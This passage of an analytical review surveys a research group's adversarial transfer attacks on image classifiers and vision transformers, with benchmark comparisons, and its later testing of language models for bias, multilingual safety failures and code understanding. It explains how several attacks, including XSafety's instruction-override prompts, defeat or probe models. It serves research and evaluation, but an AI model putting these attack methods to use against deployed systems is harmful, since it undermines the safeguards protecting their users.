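Yet Zhang and colleagues report a small gain from adding the length limit to SIM, and show an example where the object is recognisable only with the limit. The formula can't produce either result, so their code probably doesn't follow it. The figures below are success rates for examples made on Inception-v3.

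| Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| SIM | 67.7 | 17.5 |
| SIM with length limit | 68.3 | 18.3 |
| SIM with more paths | 79.7 | 21.2 |
| Both (PAM) | 81.2 | 22.4 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the extra paths. The 0.6-point gain from adding the limit to SIM is about six pictures in 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues gave SIM 32 copies to match the computation used by PAM, which had four copies on each of eight lines. But SIM's copies quickly fade to grey. By the formula, every pixel from the eighth copy onward is less than one step from grey on the 0 to 255 scale, so 25 of the 32 copies are practically blank and SIM could hardly benefit from the extra computation.

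PAM outperformed Admix, a stronger baseline, by about 4.9 points on average. Its lead was 3.0 points on ordinary hidden models, all of which were CNNs, and 6.7 points on adversarially trained ones.

### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a review that tested more than 100 transfer attacks, using the same settings within each category. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, a perturbation budget of 16, ten steps, and momentum unless an attack had its own update rule. The source model was usually ResNet-50, or a ViT for attacks designed for transformers. The 13 test models were four CNNs, four transformers and five defences.

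Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's first author, also co-wrote PAM and two of the most important baselines here, variance tuning and Admix.

Wang and colleagues' averages include the source model, so the last column below leaves it out.

| Attack | Source | All 13 models | 12 hidden models |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| Attention-based attack (CUHK, 2020) | ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
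| ATTA (CUHK, 2021) | ResNet-50 | 40.2 | 35.3 |
| NAA (CUHK, 2022) | ResNet-50 | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| SIM (2020) | ResNet-50 | 47.9 | 43.5 |
| PAM (CUHK, 2023) | ResNet-50 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Admix (2021) | ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| DEM (2020) | ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| PNA with random patches (2022) | ViT | 53.6 | 50.1 |
| TGR (CUHK, 2023) | ViT | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| VDC (CUHK, 2024) | ViT | 59.3 | 55.9 |

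ATTA, the group's 2021 attack, trains a network to apply the most damaging distortions. VDC is a later transformer attack by Zhang, Lyu and others. Wang and colleagues report an average of 22.7 for the 2020 attack, but its 13 scores average 28.0.

That attack scores within 1.5 points of plain I-FGSM on every model, so attacking the attention map added almost nothing in this test. Wu and colleagues had reported that it beat the leading attacks of its time. Perhaps the benchmark ran it without momentum, or with settings that didn't suit ResNet-50.

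NAA's advantage also shrinks. Its average success rate on hidden models is only 0.7 points above that of its predecessor, FIA, and it fools its own source model just 84.7% of the time. The choice of layer mattered a great deal in the original experiments, so a poor choice on ResNet-50 might explain some of this.

PAM still clearly beats SIM, but it has lost its lead over Admix. It beats Admix on two of the three hidden CNNs but trails it by 4 to 7 points on all four transformers. The 2023 experiments had no transformer targets, so they could not have shown this. The result would also make sense if the researchers had ranked PAM's colours on CNNs.

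TGR's earlier result holds up best. Its lead over PNA on hidden models is 8.5 points, close to the 8.8 that Zhang and colleagues reported on transformers, although the target models differ and this version of PNA also uses random patches.

Wang and colleagues also found that several published attacks do not beat established baselines, which they attribute to unfair comparisons that leave out relevant attacks. Their examples include AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which average 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for the older variance tuning. They note the same pattern among attacks that transform the picture, some of which do worse than DEM, a 2020 attack that averages gradients over copies resized in different ways. By their figures, ATTA and PAM both do worse than DEM, which the PAM paper did not include in its comparisons. The best attack of this type, from 2025, averages 91.2%.

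The attacks also compute different numbers of gradients per step, which complicates the ranking. But extra computation alone does not help. When Liu and Wang (2025) ran MI-FGSM for 300 steps instead of ten in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, its success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

### A floor of about 40%

The scores on one of the five defences, an adversarially trained model, need careful interpretation. I-FGSM fools it 39.7% of the time, MI-FGSM 40.6%, NAA 40.3%, PAM 43.0% and TGR 45.4%. The attacks' success rates differ greatly elsewhere but by less than six percentage points here, and even the weakest attack appears to succeed on about two pictures in five.

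Errors on unaltered pictures are the most likely explanation. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example whose predicted label differs from the true one, so even a useless attack would score about 39% against a model that already misclassified 39% of the unaltered pictures. In that case, PAM would have caused only 3 or 4 points of its 43.0% score. Zhang and colleagues had avoided this problem by checking the unaltered pictures first.

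The benchmark's results for targeted attacks, which must make a model choose one particular wrong label, support the same conclusion. One such attack succeeds 64.2% of the time on VGG-16 but 0.2% of the time on the adversarially trained model. A model's mistakes on clean images rarely match the attacker's chosen label, so they would add almost nothing to a targeted attack's success rate.

Liu and Wang's results complicate this explanation. On 5,000 other pictures, their weakest attacks score about 33% against the same type of defence. Their printed definition counts a success only when the attack changes the model's original answer, so existing errors shouldn't count. If they followed it, the attacks changed about a third of the answers. However, both papers point to the same public code, and the benchmark's definition compares predictions with the true labels, which would count existing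 errors. The model's accuracy on the clean pictures would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

### Newer attacks on transformers

TGR has become a standard baseline for attacks on vision transformers. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared their attack, FPR, with TGR, PNA and GNS. GNS is a successor to TGR that rescales the milder gradients more carefully than TGR does. They criticized all three for changing only the backward pass. FPR changes the forward pass by multiplying attention maps by random factors and keeping a running record of the tokens from earlier attack steps.

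Ren and colleagues report an average improvement of up to 7.0 points over the best of these competing methods. They also show that their random factors push entries in the attention maps towards 0 or 1, where the gradients through them nearly vanish. FPR thus indirectly weakens the attention gradients, which PNA and TGR weaken directly.

In the 2026 benchmark, FPR averages 62.1%, only 0.4 points more than TGR. A gap this small can easily reverse. FPR also leads the group's VDC by 2.8 points in the benchmark, but trails it by 6.6 in Liu and Wang's tests.

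Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a larger improvement in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. Their attack, LL2S, averages 75.6% in the benchmark, nearly 14 points above TGR. Much of a transformer's computation is redundant, and LL2S exploits this by randomly dropping attention weights, shuffling the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and adding tokens from the unaltered picture. It learns which of these changes to use in each block.

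In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues could drop up to 40% of the attention weights while the attack's success on the source model stayed high. As they dropped more weights, success on hidden models rose at first and then fell, and the best proportion depended on the target. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of extreme tokens that TGR removed.

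## From image attacks to testing language software and language models

While Zhang was developing transfer attacks on image classifiers, he and several of the same colleagues also studied how to test software that processes text. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) examined the quality of automatically generated test cases for such software. Five of its six authors, including Zhang and Lyu, later wrote the path-augmented method (PAM) paper with three others.

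### Test cases that change their own answer

A test case for language software consists of a text and the answer the software should give. Many testing techniques make new cases by changing a few words of a labelled text and keeping the label. This is risky because a single word can reverse the meaning. Removing "not" from "I do not like the movie" turns a negative review into a positive one. If a sentiment classifier then correctly answers "positive", the test still records an error, which Huang and colleagues call a false alarm.

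To find out how common false alarms are, they applied four techniques to texts from five datasets and produced 8,000 test cases. The classifiers appeared to get 3,262 of them wrong. They then had three people assess each of 500 apparent errors. In 44% of these, the original label no longer fitted the text, so the error was a false alarm. The changes had altered the meaning in 71% of cases and made the wording unnatural in 57%, and only 15% had neither fault.

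The abstract gives the 44% as a share of all generated test cases, but it applies only to the apparent errors. Huang and colleagues also conclude that 1,435 of the 8,000 cases triggered real errors. This seems to be a mistake, because 1,435 is 44% of the 3,262 apparent errors and is therefore an estimate of the false alarms. The number of real errors would be about 1,827.

AEON gives each generated text one score for meaning and one for naturalness. For meaning, it compares each changed word and its near neighbours with the same stretch of the original, using a language model's numerical representation of words in context. It then combines three similarities:

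Sim = 0.1 · (least similar stretch) + 0.2 · (average stretch) + 0.7 · (whole text)

Suppose one word changes in a long review. The passage around it has a similarity of 0.6 to the original, but the whole text has a similarity of 0.95 because everything else is the same. AEON's score is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.845, just below the 0.87 that Huang and colleagues required for sentiment tests. The whole-text similarity alone would have met that threshold. To measure naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and uses a language model to estimate how probable the original word is there.

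Filtering with both scores reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 26.2%. The starting rate is the same as in the human study, so the researchers may have set the thresholds on the same cases they then filtered, which would overstate the improvement. In a separate experiment, a sentiment model retrained on the test cases AEON ranked highest became more accurate and harder to attack than one retrained on randomly chosen cases.

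PAM dealt with a similar problem in images. Zhang and colleagues wanted its length limit to exclude altered copies that were "semantics-inconsistent" with the original picture, and AEON labels its faulty texts "inconsistent". An influence is plausible because the two papers share authors, but it is only inferred from their methods. PAM's altered copies only help to calculate a gradient, whereas AEON's texts are the tests themselves, so a bad one sends a developer looking for a fault that isn't there.

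AEON's formal definition of a test case also requires a minimum similarity to the original text. This limits changes in meaning much as the perturbation budget limits changes to pixels.

### Metamorphic testing

Keeping a text's label after rewording it is a simple form of metamorphic testing, which software testers use when they don't know the correct output for every input. For example, if a program adds up the prices in a shopping basket, reordering the items should leave the total unchanged, and doubling every price should double it. If either check fails, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without calculating any totals by hand. Passing both checks doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a program that always returned zero would also pass.

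An adversarial image breaks the same kind of relation, because a tiny change to the pixels should not change the label. The main difference is that a metamorphic test usually changes the input by a rule someone wrote in advance, while the group's image attacks use gradients to search for the most damaging change.

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used metamorphic testing to show that commercial and academic content moderation software often missed toxic text after changes that kept its meaning. Wu, Zhang, Yizhan Huang and Lyu, who together wrote the token gradient paper, all worked on *MTTM* too.

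### Social bias in conversational systems

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented *BiasAsker*, an automatic test for social bias, at FSE, a software engineering conference. They collected 841 social groups and 8,110 properties that people attribute to groups, such as being poor or violent. They labelled 3,089 of the properties "Discard", leaving 5,021. *BiasAsker* combines groups and properties into questions, so it can test pairings that nobody has recorded as a stereotype.

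BiasAsker measures absolute and relative bias. A system shows absolute bias if it agrees that one group is better than another, picks one when asked to choose, or explains why one is better. To measure relative bias, BiasAsker asks the same questions about each group separately and calculates how often the system answers favourably. The relative bias rate is the variance of those frequencies. The rate is 0.04 if a system answers favourably 70% of the time for one group and 30% for another, and zero if it does so equally often for both. This comparison works like a metamorphic test, because swapping the group should not change the answer.

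Commercial chatbots often deflect openly insulting questions, so the researchers also asked positively worded ones, such as which group is smarter. They tested eight commercial systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-3, and two research models. BiasAsker's automatic classification of replies as biased or unbiased matched human judgement on 93% of 2,600 sampled replies.

On average, about 20% of the questions triggered biased behaviour. The abstract puts the figure at 32.83%, which is the highest rate for any one system. That system was Jovi, a phone assistant that the researchers had to question by hand, so the rate rests on at most 780 questions. Systems that a program could query received 18,396 questions about absolute bias. Companies have long since replaced these versions, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

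### Safety in ten languages

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) asked whether safety training that is mostly in English also works in other languages. Their benchmark, XSafety, has 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues, including insults, crime, privacy and attempts to override a model's instructions. Professional translators corrected machine translations of these prompts, bringing the total to 28,000 across ten languages. The figures below are percentages of unsafe responses.

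| Model | English | Average of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 15.9 | 37.4 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3 | 18.7 | 29.9 (Japanese) |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 14.6 | 23.6 | 36.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 6.0 | 33.4 | 81.6 (Bengali) |

LLaMA-2-Chat did not support Arabic or Bengali, so its average covers seven languages instead of nine. Every model was safest in English. Part of the gap may reflect weaker skills in the other languages. ChatGPT did worst on a multiple-choice test that asks which option is physically dangerous, and a model can fail that test just by misunderstanding the question.

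For the other 13 issues, Google Translate translated each response into English, and ChatGPT then judged whether it was safe. People agreed with 88.5% of a sample of these judgements. An error rate of 11.5% is large compared with some of the differences in the table, but a larger human check supports the main finding. For ChatGPT's responses in eight languages, human annotators found 2.3% unsafe in English and an average of 8.5% unsafe in the other seven. The automatic judgements of the same sample gave 2.0% and 10.4%, which overstates the gap somewhat. For LLaMA-2-Chat, the gap was about 15 points by both methods.

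Wang and colleagues also told ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the original language. Across four languages and three difficult issues, this cut unsafe responses from 16.8% to 9.7%. It helped far more in Russian (13.0% to 2.7%) than in Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%). These models are obsolete too, so the scores do not describe current ones.

### The group's 2025 tests

BiasAsker counts any choice between two groups as biased, even if a factual answer exists. In *Fact-or-Fair*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) separated factual questions from judgements about individuals, where a group average should not decide the answer. They based the factual questions on 19 US statistics, such as life expectancy and homeownership, and asked which group had the highest or lowest value. Of the six language models and four image generators they tested, GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 did particularly well.

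Huang and colleagues proved that accuracy limits how evenly a model can spread its answers. If it answers a set of questions with k options correctly a fraction a of the time, its evenness score, which runs from 0 to 1, can be at most

g_k(a) = −[(1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a · log a] / log k

The limit is about 0.68 with four options and 70% accuracy, and zero at full accuracy. It applies to a single set of questions, so a model can still be accurate on factual questions and even-handed on questions about individuals.

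*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models understand computer programs. A model predicts the output of a short program, then tries again after the researchers alter the program without changing the correct answer. This largely avoids the problem that AEON addressed, because the researchers could run each altered program to check that it still worked.

Renaming variables, complicating conditions and adding irrelevant code together reduced the accuracy of 17 models by an average of 14.0 percentage points when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Misleading comments alone reduced it by 13.5 points. On human-written programs, just replacing meaningful names with generic ones reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 16.8 points, so the model had been relying partly on the names. Three models trained to reason at length resisted most changes better, but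 used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text a model produces). One of them, QwQ-32B, produced more than 12,000 redundant tokens in response to plausible but false hints.

In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of changes on a larger set of 26 models, including GPT-5, and reported an average decline of 14.1%. The decline probably varied widely between models, since their scores on unaltered programs ranged from 28.8% to 98.1%.

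### Did the attacks lead to the language tests?

The language tests may be a continuation of the adversarial work, and the author lists support this for the earliest papers. The table shows who else from the image research took part, and Lyu is an author of every paper in it.

| Paper | Wu | Zhang | Jen-tse Huang | Wenxuan Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AEON (2022) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
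| MTTM (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BiasAsker (2023) | No | No | No | Yes |
| XSafety (2023) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fact-or-Fair (2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CodeCrash (2025) | No | No | Yes | No |
| TREAT (2025) | No | No | No | No |

The group has also connected image attacks with language testing in some of its own writing. In a footnote to the AEON paper, Huang and colleagues count attacks on language models as software testing, because adversarial examples can serve as test cases. They add that attacks on image models inspired one line of language testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis that Lyu supervised, Wang (2024) describes MTTM and XSafety as red-teaming, which means acting as an attacker to find a system's failures.

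The language papers share the image papers' aim of finding failures so that developers can fix them, though BiasAsker and XSafety tested products already in wide use.

Both kinds of work treat the system under test as a black box. A transfer attack relies on a source model, whereas BiasAsker sends questions to the system and reads the replies. BiasAsker is closer to an attack that queries its target directly, although it does not use the replies to refine its next question.

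The other reading is that the language tests come mainly from software testing, which fits their methods better. None of BiasAsker, XSafety, *Fact-or-Fair*, *CodeCrash* or TREAT searches for failures with gradients, a pixel-style perturbation budget or a source model. Wan and colleagues say that they "treat a conversational AI system as a black-box software system", and they call the difficulty of recognising a biased reply the test oracle problem, a software testing term for not knowing the correct output. Lam and colleagues built *CodeCrash* partly on earlier methods for altering programs without changing what they do. The AEON paper also cites a 2001 study of code coverage and software reliability that Lyu co-wrote long before his work on image attacks.

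Wang's thesis places its research in "both software testing and natural language processing", so the red-teaming label does not rule out this second reading. AEON also appeared before PAM and TGR, which suggests that the work did not simply move from images to language. Zhang worked on the image attacks as well as on AEON and MTTM, so the attacks probably had some direct influence on those two projects. For the later tests, the evidence points more strongly to the influence of software testing, although Huang and Wang provide some continuity in personnel.
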